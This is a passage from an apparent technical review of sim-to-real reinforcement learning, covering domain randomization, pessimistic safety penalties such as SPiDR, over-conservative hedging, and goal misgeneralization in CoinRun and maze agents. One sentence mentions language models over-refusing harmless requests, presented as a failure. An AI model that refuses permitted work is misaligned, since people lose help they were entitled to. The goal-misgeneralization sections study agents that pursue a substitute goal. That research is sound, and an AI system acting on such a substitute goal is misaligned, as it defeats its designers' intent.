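As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, which trains in a single standard simulator and protects against errors by giving extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future reward and cost. On the real Go1, RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials (plus or minus 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The two methods had performed comparably on simulated tasks from one standard benchmark. As and colleagues believe RAMU failed on the hardware mainly because it did not use randomization, and they note that engineers could combine the two. On this reading, the Go1 needed varied training to stay upright and an added penalty to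 stay within its joint limits.

On the car, As and colleagues tried a simpler precaution, plain randomization with a lower budget in simulation (7.5, then zero). This reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, partly because the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the zero budget. A lower budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty falls mostly on states where the simulators' predictions differ.

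SPiDR's success depended on choosing λ. The SPiDR paper recommends starting on the real robot with a large value, then lowering it until the real cost comes close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and choosing that value takes some knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. Lowering λ over later real-world runs is meant to recover performance lost to caution.

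### Whether wider ranges close the gap

As and colleagues used a simulated version of the race car to test whether wider training ranges would restore safety. They widened the range of a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. With plain randomization, the car still broke the safety limit at every width.

The likely reason is that the training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them. Widening the throttle range trains the policy on faster and slower cars, but none of them behaves like a car with realistic tyres. As and colleagues accept that widening a range may improve safety in general, but argue that it cannot replace pessimism when safety has to be assured.

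*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) provides evidence on both skill and safety. Han and Feng trained policies with and without randomization and tested them in 64 new simulated environments with shifted conditions. In PointGoal2, a robot moves towards a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones and loose vases. In the driving task, an automated car follows a human driver and tries to smooth out changes in speed without causing a rear-end collision. The table shows average scores in training and in the shifted test.

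| Task and cost limit | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2, limit 10 | No randomization | 92.98 → 91.43 | 9.70 → 29.62 |
| PointGoal2, limit 10 | Plain randomization | 61.20 → 83.17 | 9.63 → 35.92 |
| PointGoal2, limit 10 | SPiDR | 35.45 → 43.44 | 9.95 → 11.20 |
| Driving, limit 20 | No randomization | 477.70 → 284.44 | 19.27 → 30.98 |
| Driving, limit 20 | Plain randomization | 455.19 → 405.28 | 15.38 → 21.58 |
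| Driving, limit 20 | SPiDR | 441.34 → 279.88 | 15.55 → 18.53 |

On PointGoal2, plain randomization gained reward under the shift, but its cost rose to 3.6 times the limit. The robot earns reward there by getting closer to the goals, so cutting through hazards can raise both its reward and its cost, as with the robot in the busy ward. Randomization did not improve safety on this task. Its average cost was higher than without randomization, though the results vary enough that the difference may be noise. All three methods also finished training with costs just under the limit, which left them almost no margin.

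In the driving task, by contrast, randomization helped both skill and safety. Without it, the policy lost 40% of its reward and exceeded the safety limit by 55%. With it, the policy lost 11% of its reward and still exceeded the limit by 8%. Rewards varied a lot between runs, but the benefit to safety is clear.

SPiDR came much closer to the limit on PointGoal2, exceeding it only slightly, and met it on the driving task, at a considerable loss of reward. The PointGoal2 result shows that SPiDR's success on the robots tested by As and colleagues does not automatically carry over to every shift.

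Han and Feng's method stayed within both limits, with costs of 8.86 and 16.80, and earned more reward than SPiDR. It uses recent experience to estimate what kind of environment the agent is in. Early in a deployment, when the estimate is poor, the method gives more weight to high-cost outcomes, so the agent acts cautiously. The agent becomes less cautious as the estimate improves.

Han and Feng tested the cautious start by removing it. The cost on PointGoal2 then began above the limit and fell as the agent gathered experience. This kind of adaptation makes randomized policies skilful, but it also means they can exceed a safety limit before they have adapted. A delivery robot that learns how slippery a floor is from its first slide loses only a second or two of delivery time, but the slide may injure someone.

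Hardware trials of a walking robot suggest that the kind of variation also matters for falls. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares three policies on uneven ground in a facility that imitates the surface of the Moon. The policies trained on varied slopes and with no randomization both did well, but the one trained with varied friction fell in some trials. The trials recorded falls and successes without a separate safety cost, and the slope training included extra practice, so they are weak evidence about breadth itself. But they show that randomizing one parameter does not ensure steadier walking on ground that differs in another respect.

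### Lava in grids and platform games

The standard grid agents of Kenton and colleagues performed near-optimally on the 1,000 grids used in training but still entered lava on unseen grids. The experiment's curves for grids solved and grids that ended in lava, each plotted against the number of training grids, do not establish that safety lagged behind skill. Each run ends with the agent at the goal, in lava or out of time, so every run that ends in lava also counts as a failure to solve the grid. An agent that enters lava on 5% of unseen grids can solve at most 95% of them, which is a shortfall in skill as well as safety.

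The share of unsolved grids that end in lava would better measure whether safety lags behind skill. Suppose an agent trained on a few grids solves 40% of unseen ones, enters lava on 30% and runs out of time on 30%, so half of its failures are catastrophic. If, after training on many more grids, it solves 80%, enters lava on 10% and runs out of time on 10%, the share is still half, and safety has kept pace with skill. If it instead solves 80%, enters lava on 18% and runs out of time on 2%, the share rises to 90%, and the agent has improved much more at reaching goals than at avoiding lava. The finding that some catastrophes remained is consistent with either case.

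The researchers also tried to reduce the catastrophes without adding grids. One method trained nine networks and averaged their ratings of each action. A single network may wrongly rate a step into lava as excellent, but the other eight are unlikely to make the same mistake. According to OATML (2019), the Oxford research group's own summary of the work, this kind of change reduced catastrophes even when agents had trained on few grids.

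Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in the platform game CoinRun. A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent cannot change where it lands once it is in the air. On the grids, a dangerous move takes effect immediately. OATML suspects that averaging also made the agent's successive actions less consistent, which matters when momentum carries the agent forward.

Disagreement among the networks was still a useful warning. Kenton and colleagues used the average and spread of five CoinRun agents' estimates to predict whether a catastrophe was about to happen, so that a person could step in, and tested the predictions on 1,000 levels. Adding the spread helped most when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the prediction covered only the next step. It helped less with 200 training levels or a window of ten steps. A warning one step ahead may come too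 late in this game, because the agent may already have jumped.

SPiDR also relies on disagreement, but during training and between simulators instead of trained agents. A policy can therefore avoid a risky approach well before the moment of danger, provided the simulators disagree about what would happen.

### Testing policies against the real world

SPiDR is one of several attempts to guarantee safe transfer. Another is *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025), which builds on earlier work that made transfer safe only if the safety-related dynamics were the same in training and in use. Under that condition, a delivery robot would need the hospital's floors to be exactly as slippery as the simulator's. Zubia and colleagues first make the agent robust in the controlled environment, where accidents do no harm. They then prove, under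 assumptions they consider mild, that it stays safe when the safety-related dynamics change, and their experiments support the result.

A different approach is to check each policy with real-world data. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure under its assumptions, and does not certify a particular policy in a particular building. The paper's method, Dejavu, tests a new policy before it acts in the building, but requires a policy that is already working safely.

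The test reweights recorded runs of the existing policy to estimate what the new one would do. If the robot takes a shortcut past patients on 10% of deliveries under the existing policy and would take it on 20% under the new one, the ratio is two, so the costs recorded after that choice count double. For a longer run, the test multiplies the ratios for each action together. It uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, and approves the policy only if that limit is within the budget.

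Repeated testing creates a further problem, because even a reliable test will eventually approve an unsafe policy by chance. Tangri and Calliess fix a total probability of error, α, and divide it among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets α/2, the second α/6 and the third α/12. The shares never add up to more than α, so the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy stays below α. After a successful test, Dejavu also passes unused shares on to later tests.

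In this scheme, a poor simulator produces policies that fail the test or need more real data to pass, but it cannot make the test unsafe. In three simulated benchmarks with deliberately optimistic training simulators, both Dejavu and SPiDR stayed within the limits, and Dejavu earned more reward. SPiDR needed a separately tuned penalty for each environment, but it used no data from the target environment, while Dejavu was allowed up to one million steps in one benchmark and ten million in the other two. The test assumes that the target environment does not change over time, which would not be true of a hospital whose floors are wet only in the mornings.

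*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy from simulation as a fallback while the robot continues to learn in the real world. Before each action, the system adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the total would reach the budget, the fallback takes over immediately. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the robot may take an action with an estimated future cost of 12, but an estimate of 16 would trigger the fallback.

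Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps expected cost within the budget throughout learning, and they also ran it on real hardware. The robot can gradually try faster behaviour that its original training would have ruled out. The proof assumes that the fallback policy is safe in the real world, so engineers who train it in simulation still have to make sure it stays safe on the real robot.

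## What an overly wide randomization range costs

SPiDR's penalty often improved safety but reduced reward. Domain randomization without a penalty can also make a robot cautious if its ranges are too wide. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a wider distribution covers larger simulator errors but makes learning harder and can produce a more conservative policy. Such a policy gives up performance to stay acceptable across many conditions, including some the real robot will never meet.

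### Why a policy hedges

Suppose a motor in the delivery robot's arm has to slide a tray forward by exactly one unit. The policy sends a command u, and the tray moves by gu, where the gain g is the strength of the motor. The loss is (1 − gu)², so moving too far costs as much as stopping short by the same distance. The policy does not know g and must choose one command for every motor in the training range. Its average loss is

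E[(1 − gu)²] = 1 − 2u·E[g] + u²·E[g²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best fixed command,

u\* = E[g] / E[g²],

with an average loss of 1 − E[g]²/E[g²]. Since E[g²] equals E[g]² plus the variance of g, widening the range around the same centre raises the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. The best command therefore shrinks as the range widens.

| Training range of g (uniform) | Best fixed command | Average loss over the range | Loss on a real motor with g = 1 |
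|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.2 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2–1.8 | 0.824 | 0.176 | 0.031 |

The real motor is at the centre of both ranges, so the wider range brings no benefit here. It makes the robot push the tray 18% short every time, and the loss on the real motor is almost 180 times as large as with the narrower range.

The policy errs towards doing too little because the command has more effect on a strong motor than on a weak one. With u = 1, a motor with g = 1.8 overshoots by 0.8 and a motor with g = 0.2 falls short by 0.8, so their losses are equal. Lowering the command by 0.01 reduces the overshoot by 0.018 but adds only 0.002 to the shortfall.

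In an extreme case, the engineers do not know whether the motor is wired backwards, so the simulator draws g = 1 or g = −1 with equal probability. Then E[g] = 0, so the best fixed command is zero and the robot does not move. Either motor would be easy to control if the policy received the sign of g as an input.

### A humanoid trained on three ranges

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of randomization ranges for TOCABI, a 1.8 m tall humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg. They trained the policies in one simulator and measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in a second simulator, set to the robot's normal properties.

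| Ranges | Mass of each body part, relative to normal | Motor strength | Delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8–1.2 | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6–1.4 | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4–1.6 | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Errors in sideways speed and turning were similar for all three, but the error in forward speed was about a third larger with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges. Cha and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to conservative behaviour.

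The narrow ranges probably did worst because the two simulators compute physics differently, so even "normal" conditions in the second simulator differed from those the policy was trained on in the first. Hedging cannot explain this result, because if it were the only influence, the narrow policy would have followed its commands most closely.

Cha and colleagues report that widening the ranges generally makes policies more robust to unfamiliar dynamics, but they give figures only for the reference policy. They had 2,048 simulated robots walk at 0.4 m/s for 20 seconds. The policy succeeded in 94.1% of runs within its training ranges and in 89.5% when the test ranges extended about 10% further. Their comparison between policies therefore measures how much the wide ranges reduce performance in normal conditions, but not how much they improve robustness under unfamiliar dynamics.

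In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of condition, though only in simulation. They used 18 standard control tasks, three learning algorithms and five levels of randomization. At the widest level, body mass varied from 0.5 to 1.8 times its normal value. They tested the policies in 15 worlds close to normal and 15 further from it.

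In near-normal worlds, policies trained with a little randomization often did better than those trained with none, but widening the range further could reduce the gain. In the more distant worlds, the two widest levels did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though their training ranges covered the test conditions. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrowest ranges did well in the distant worlds, all of which lay outside those ranges.

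Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide ranges make the task harder to learn and leave less practice in any one region. More training can make up for the reduced practice, but it won't stop a policy from hedging if the policy cannot tell which motor it has. Hamed and colleagues' results come from the best of several training runs at each level of randomization, so they are better evidence of what each level can achieve than of how reliably it does so.

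### Timid arms and impossible pegs

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), Chebotar, Handa and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. The arm learned the task when the position had a standard deviation of 2 cm. At wider spreads, up to 10 cm, it reached the handle but failed to pull the drawer open. When they varied the position in all three directions, any spread wider than 2 cm stopped the arm from even learning to reach the handle.

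The wider-range policies, which Chebotar and colleagues call conservative, more likely had too little practice at the difficult part of the task than too little information about where the cabinet was. The motor example does not describe them well, because their inputs included the position of the handle. Training stopped after 200 iterations at every width, and most of the reward came from reaching the handle, so an arm that only learned to reach already scored fairly well.

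In another task, a robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. Chebotar and colleagues tried wide ranges for the sizes of the peg and the box with the hole, and for the properties of the rope. Many of the resulting simulated tasks had no solution, because the peg was too large for the hole or the rope was too short. Training on those tasks takes time and rewards no useful behaviour. They also found that very wide ranges could make the physics simulation break down.

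Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, examined whether agents should train equally on every environment in a range. In one test, an agent had to land a spacecraft gently, and they varied the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20, with 13 as the normal value. Weak engines made landing harder. An agent trained uniformly on the whole range failed with weak engines, but one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range.

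Both agents had trained on the hard cases, but these made up only a quarter of the landings under uniform sampling. The width of a range is therefore an incomplete description of training, because it leaves out how often the hard cases come up. In other tasks, Mehta and colleagues found that uniform sampling produced inconsistent policies, some of which lost good behaviour they had learned earlier.

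### Three faults that look alike

Engineers may call a robot "too conservative" when its training has one of several faults. One is hedging, where every training world may be solvable but no single action suits them all. Another is that part of the range contains worlds where no policy can succeed. One way to distinguish these two faults is to train a second policy that receives the world's parameters as input. If it succeeds where the original policy is overly cautious, the problem is missing information. If it still fails after thorough training, those worlds may be unsolvable.

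The third fault is optimizing for a worst case that never occurs. Ordinary domain randomization maximizes average reward, so a rare and extreme world has limited influence. Some methods instead maximize reward in the worst world, so one unrealistic world can determine the whole policy.

For example, suppose that 99% of simulated motors have g = 1 and 1% have g = 3. The command with the lowest average loss is 1.02/1.08 = 0.944, and its loss on a normal motor is 0.003. The command with the smallest worst-case loss is 0.5, because both motors then miss the target by half a unit. Its loss on a normal motor is 0.25, about 80 times as large. If motors with triple strength exist only in the simulator, the 0.5 command makes the robot push every tray half as far as it should, with no benefit.

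### Working out the world from experience

A remedy for hedging is to give the policy enough memory to work out which world it is in. In the tray example, dividing the distance moved by the command reveals g, and the next command can be exactly 1/g. Over 20 moves with the wide range, a policy that learns from its first move loses 0.176 on average, compared with 3.5 for one that repeats the same compromise. (This assumes accurate sensors and a motor that can carry out any command.)

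Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, applied this remedy to very broad training. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. They then tested it in simulation on models of ten real robots that were not used in training, and scored how far each moved towards a goal, from 0 to 1. The policy could use many seconds of past experience, including earlier falls.

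The policy trained on a very wide range of robots averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Specialist policies, each trained on the robot it controlled, averaged 0.99, so the wide range reduced performance only slightly. A policy with a different kind of memory network scored only 0.37 after the same training. Another, which had a short memory but received a description of each robot's body, scored 0.78.

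A policy trained on a very wide range can make mistakes while it learns to control a robot. When Liu and colleagues ran theirs on a very unstable two-legged robot without ankle motors, it failed on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. Training it also took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist policy, although one run served a huge variety of robots.

Memory helps only if the policy has learned to interpret what it remembers. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that existing policies with memory rely on correlations instead of learning to predict the physics. For conditions that may lie outside the training range, it proposes improving the policy further with a learned model of the new dynamics. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) addresses hedging differently, by using the desired gait from a simulator to guide a policy that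 trains with randomization. Its walking robots followed speed commands more closely in simulation and on hardware.

### Fitting the ranges to real data

Fitting the ranges to real data can remove impossible cases, provided the real task is possible. Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, does this by alternating between simulation and the real robot:

1. Train a policy on a modest starting range.
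2. Run it a few times on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulated worlds with different parameters.
4. Shift the training distribution towards parameters that reproduce the real recordings most closely.
5. Train again and repeat.

If p is the current distribution of the parameters ξ, step 4 looks for a new distribution q that minimizes

E_{ξ∼q}[ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ] subject to KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ε.

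Here D measures the difference between a simulated recording τ_ξ and the real one. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p, and the limit ε keeps the training worlds from changing too much at once.

Chebotar and colleagues made three real runs in each round. The real robot at first missed the hole with its peg, but after two rounds it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. On the real drawer, one of the arm's fingers initially pushed too hard on the handle and forced the gripper open. After one round, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials. They also tested SimOpt on a simulated cabinet moved 15 cm from its original position, and the arm learned to open it after three rounds.

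Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, point out that a close match between recordings is only a proxy for good performance. They instead chose the distribution that led to the highest return in the target world. Compared with an untuned default, this raised average performance by 102% for a hopping robot and 80% for a walking one. The target in these tests was a second simulator, not the real world, and they had to train a policy and test it there for every candidate distribution.

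Both methods must run unfinished policies in the target world, which is risky if mistakes there can hurt someone. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a version that fits the distribution to existing recordings before training. But recordings cover only the conditions present when they were made. If engineers fit the delivery robot's friction range to recordings from dry afternoons, they may leave out wet mornings, when the robot needs to be most careful. Selecting ranges by return alone could have the same effect, since a range without slippery floors may well produce a faster robot.

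Two recent guides, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) and *Physical AI* (2026), recommend that engineers measure what they can, then randomize what remains uncertain. Once engineers have weighed the delivery robot, for instance, its mass needs only a narrow range, but its load and the wetness of the floor will keep changing.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that teams now know excessive randomization makes policies conservative, so they have largely given up heavy randomization and instead measure their robots more rigorously. However, measurements tuned for one simulator may not carry over to another, so a team that switches simulators may have to repeat much of the work, a problem Morgenstein and colleagues call "simulator lock-in".

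### Practising more where the policy struggles

Mehta and colleagues kept the randomization ranges but changed how often each world came up. They trained a network to classify recorded runs as coming from the standard world or a randomized one. Their sampler then more often picked worlds where the agent's behaviour looked different from its behaviour in the standard world, because they assumed the agent still had something to learn there.

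On the landing task, the agent did nearly as well as one trained on the hand-picked range. Mehta and colleagues also tested five policies from each method on two real robot-arm tasks, with different motor strengths or friction. Adaptive sampling's results were similar to or better than those of uniform sampling, and they varied less.

The same method made unsolvable cases more damaging. In an early version of the landing task, engine strength ranged from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the spacecraft almost always hit the ground too fast, whatever the agent did. The sampler concentrated on these cases, and the policy degenerated. The sampler's lopsided choices helped the researchers find the problem, which they fixed by raising the lower limit.

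Akkaya and colleagues' automatic method has the opposite weakness. It stops widening the range where the policy fails, which tends to keep impossible environments out of training but may also exclude difficult ones that the robot will meet.

### Keeping pessimism for harm

Engineers usually optimize for the worst case because they fear an accident, and they can often apply the worst-case assumption only to the accident. Suppose the tray's target is 1 unit away and a wall stands 0.3 units beyond it. The engineers expect the motor's gain to be between 0.8 and 1.2, but for safety they want to allow for 0.2 to 1.8. To keep the tray off the wall at a gain of 1.8, the command can be at most 1.3/1.8 = 0.722.

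The robot needs this limit only near the wall. In open space it can use 0.987, the best command for the motors the engineers expect. Near the wall, the limit protects against an unusually strong motor but makes a normal one stop 28% short. SPiDR applies the same principle by adding pessimism only to the safety cost.

This remedy works only if the engineers included the relevant harm in the cost function. If they count contact with walls but forget contact with people's feet, the robot will learn to avoid only the walls.

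### Whether a timid robot is a safe one

The wide range in the tray example did make collisions less likely. If motors actually vary from 0.2 to 1.8, the strongest 14% of them cause a collision with the wall under the hedged command of 0.824, compared with 30% under the command of 0.987. But this protection was a by-product of reducing the average distance from the target, and the policy would have learned the same command if the wall had been closer.

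Hedging can cause an accident when doing too little is dangerous. Suppose the same kind of motor moves a robot's leg, which has to travel at least 0.7 units to catch the robot's weight. If the real motor is slightly weak (g = 0.8), the bolder command moves the leg 0.79 units and the robot stays upright, but the hedged command moves it only 0.66 units and the robot falls. Language models can also fail by doing too little, as when they over-refuse, meaning they decline harmless requests.

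Slow movement can also make a safety score look better than it should. A delivery robot that halves its speed passes fewer people per hour, so its collisions per hour fall even if its collisions per delivery do not. Slowing down may well make each collision gentler, but engineers would need to measure the force of impact to know.

Cha and colleagues' humanoid was slow and prone to falling. In one simulated test under normal conditions, the reference-range policy averaged only 0.42 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with the tracking error of 0.201 m/s reported elsewhere in the study, since an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s implies an error at least that large. On soft, rough ground with altered feet, the humanoid collapsed within six seconds under the policies from all three training runs.

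They then compared these policies with ones trained on a different kind of variation. They used small random neural networks to disturb the forces in the robot's joints based on how it was moving, instead of varying its physical properties. The resulting policies averaged 0.83 m/s in normal conditions and stayed upright on the soft, rough ground. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of variation, because half of the simulated robots in this group trained without the disturbances, which gave the policy regular practice in near-normal conditions.

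The difference also appeared on the real robot, which was fitted with modified feet and extra batteries and had to cross a thick gym mat. All the policies trained with ordinary randomization fell, and all those trained with the new disturbances got across.

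## Whether training separates the intended goal from a substitute

The disturbances that helped Cha and colleagues' humanoid cross the gym mat improved a skill. The kind of variation in training also affects which goal an agent learns to pursue, and even very broad training can fail to teach the intended goal if it leaves out one type of situation.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level, next to the end wall. An agent that learns to go right therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to reach the coin, and training on more such levels doesn't change this.

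### A coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the ordinary game and tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still cleared obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization. To separate it from a plain loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded run τ. One treats the policy as an agent with some reward function R, and averages over the possible reward functions:

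p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of R. The other treats the policy as a device that follows fixed rules without a goal, and averages over possible devices to give p_device(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is, on average, larger than p_device(τ).

In a small grid, the researchers could calculate the probability that a policy was an agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the games they relied on the agents' visible behavior.

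The share of moved coins an agent collects needs careful interpretation, because an agent running right will hit many coins by accident. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that ignored coins. The study suggests that this small advantage may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

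To find out what the agents were pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". Its value network, which estimates future reward and guides the policy during training, had instead learned to give its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those ratings.

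In CoinRun, the failure largely disappeared when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and placing it at random more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, even where no training coin had been.

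Separating the goal from a substitute took more variation in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese in the top-right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. This helped, but the agent kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

Varied training also contributes to goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent can misgeneralize a goal only if it has trained in varied environments, because an agent with narrow training tends to memorize sequences of actions and act incompetently elsewhere. Varied training helps the agent's skills carry over to new environments, where it can then competently pursue the wrong goal.

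### How a wrong goal passes in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyze mathematically how often distinguishing situations must appear in training. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the substitute goal earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is ideal for the substitute is also ideal for the intended goal, so training there can never penalize such a policy.

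Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use. Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so let the tolerance ε be how far below the best possible average return it may stop. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, but pursues the substitute perfectly in use and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

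Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is in the top-left corner 99% of the time and somewhere else 1% of the time, so α = 0.01. The tolerance is 0.02. A policy that always heads for the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it is not (ignoring the small deductions for longer routes). Its average return in training is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

The best possible average return is 1, so the policy loses 0.01, half of what the tolerance allows. A mouse that seeks the cheese but gets lost in one maze in a hundred would get the same training score. If the cheese is never in the corner during deployment, the policy's return falls to 0.

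Reducing the tolerance below α lowers the possible failure rate but does not eliminate it. At a tolerance of 0.005, the policy that always heads for the corner no longer qualifies, but a policy that ignores the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels still does, because it loses exactly 0.005. If the levels in use resemble the distinguishing levels, this second policy could fail in half of them. In this example, the possible failure rate in use is ε/α, so reducing it to 10% would require a tolerance of 0.001.

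The proof constructs a bad policy that training could accept, but does not show that training will find it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly states that when training does not distinguish between two goals that diverge in new situations, it may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in those situations.

### Choosing levels by regret

In the example, the average hid a complete failure because the levels that revealed it were rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train on regret instead, which measures how much return a policy π gives up on a particular level θ:

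G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Regret on a level is the best policy's expected return minus the agent's, both measured under the intended goal. A mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere.

Now add an adversary, a program that selects training levels to make the policy's regret as large as possible. It would select only levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse's average loss would jump from 0.01 to 1. Training would have to change the policy. Minimax regret is the objective of finding the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest:

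min_π max_θ G(π; θ).

The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum comes within ε of the best possible return in use, under any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. A policy that can see the whole level could act perfectly in each one, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. If ε is 0.02, the mouse would earn at least 0.98 in use, whatever α was.

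The guarantee weakens when the policy cannot observe everything that matters. A delivery robot that cannot sense how slippery a floor is will do worse on some floors than a robot built for them. If those floors make 0.3 the smallest achievable worst-case regret, the objective does not favor lowering regret below 0.3 on any other floor, including crowded ones where the robot could have acted perfectly.

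Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried having the adversary select the levels with the lowest return, but this failed for the same reason that unrealistic worst cases distort robot training. The adversary filled its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels, and the agents did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

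### Results in three mazes

Finding the true worst case is impractical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximate methods of regret-based environment design, which chooses training levels automatically. The simpler one is PLR⊥.

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary generator and estimate the current policy's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
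3. At intervals, train the policy on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited copies that have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Both methods require a value for the best possible return on a level. The practical version estimates this as the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated it exactly from the shortest routes, which is feasible only in simple environments.

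They compared these methods with domain randomization on a fixed mixture of levels, and gave every method the same number of training steps in a given maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for reference.

| Maze | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
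| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the randomized agents did well on ordinary levels and failed on distinguishing ones. They were still skillful on the distinguishing levels, but they went efficiently to the empty corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

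The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

The exception was the Keys and Chests maze, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. When there are only three keys, it makes sense to collect them all, but with ten keys and three chests, collecting more than three wastes time.

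Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failure to the regret estimate. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best recorded return understates what is achievable and the estimated regret is too low. The adversary then neglects the levels that would correct the agent. This affected ACCEL more than PLR⊥, apparently because ACCEL's greater freedom to create levels let it follow the faulty estimates further. When regret was calculated exactly, ACCEL worked in this maze too.

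The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on the experimental setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish easy to notice by including its position six times in the agent's input. When they included it only once, even randomization was fairly robust at small shares.

Longer training also helped a little. When 0.1% of the levels in the same maze were distinguishing levels, randomization gradually stopped failing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not make randomization as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. More data can therefore make up for rare distinguishing situations, but a lot more is needed.

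### Relevant variation and total variation

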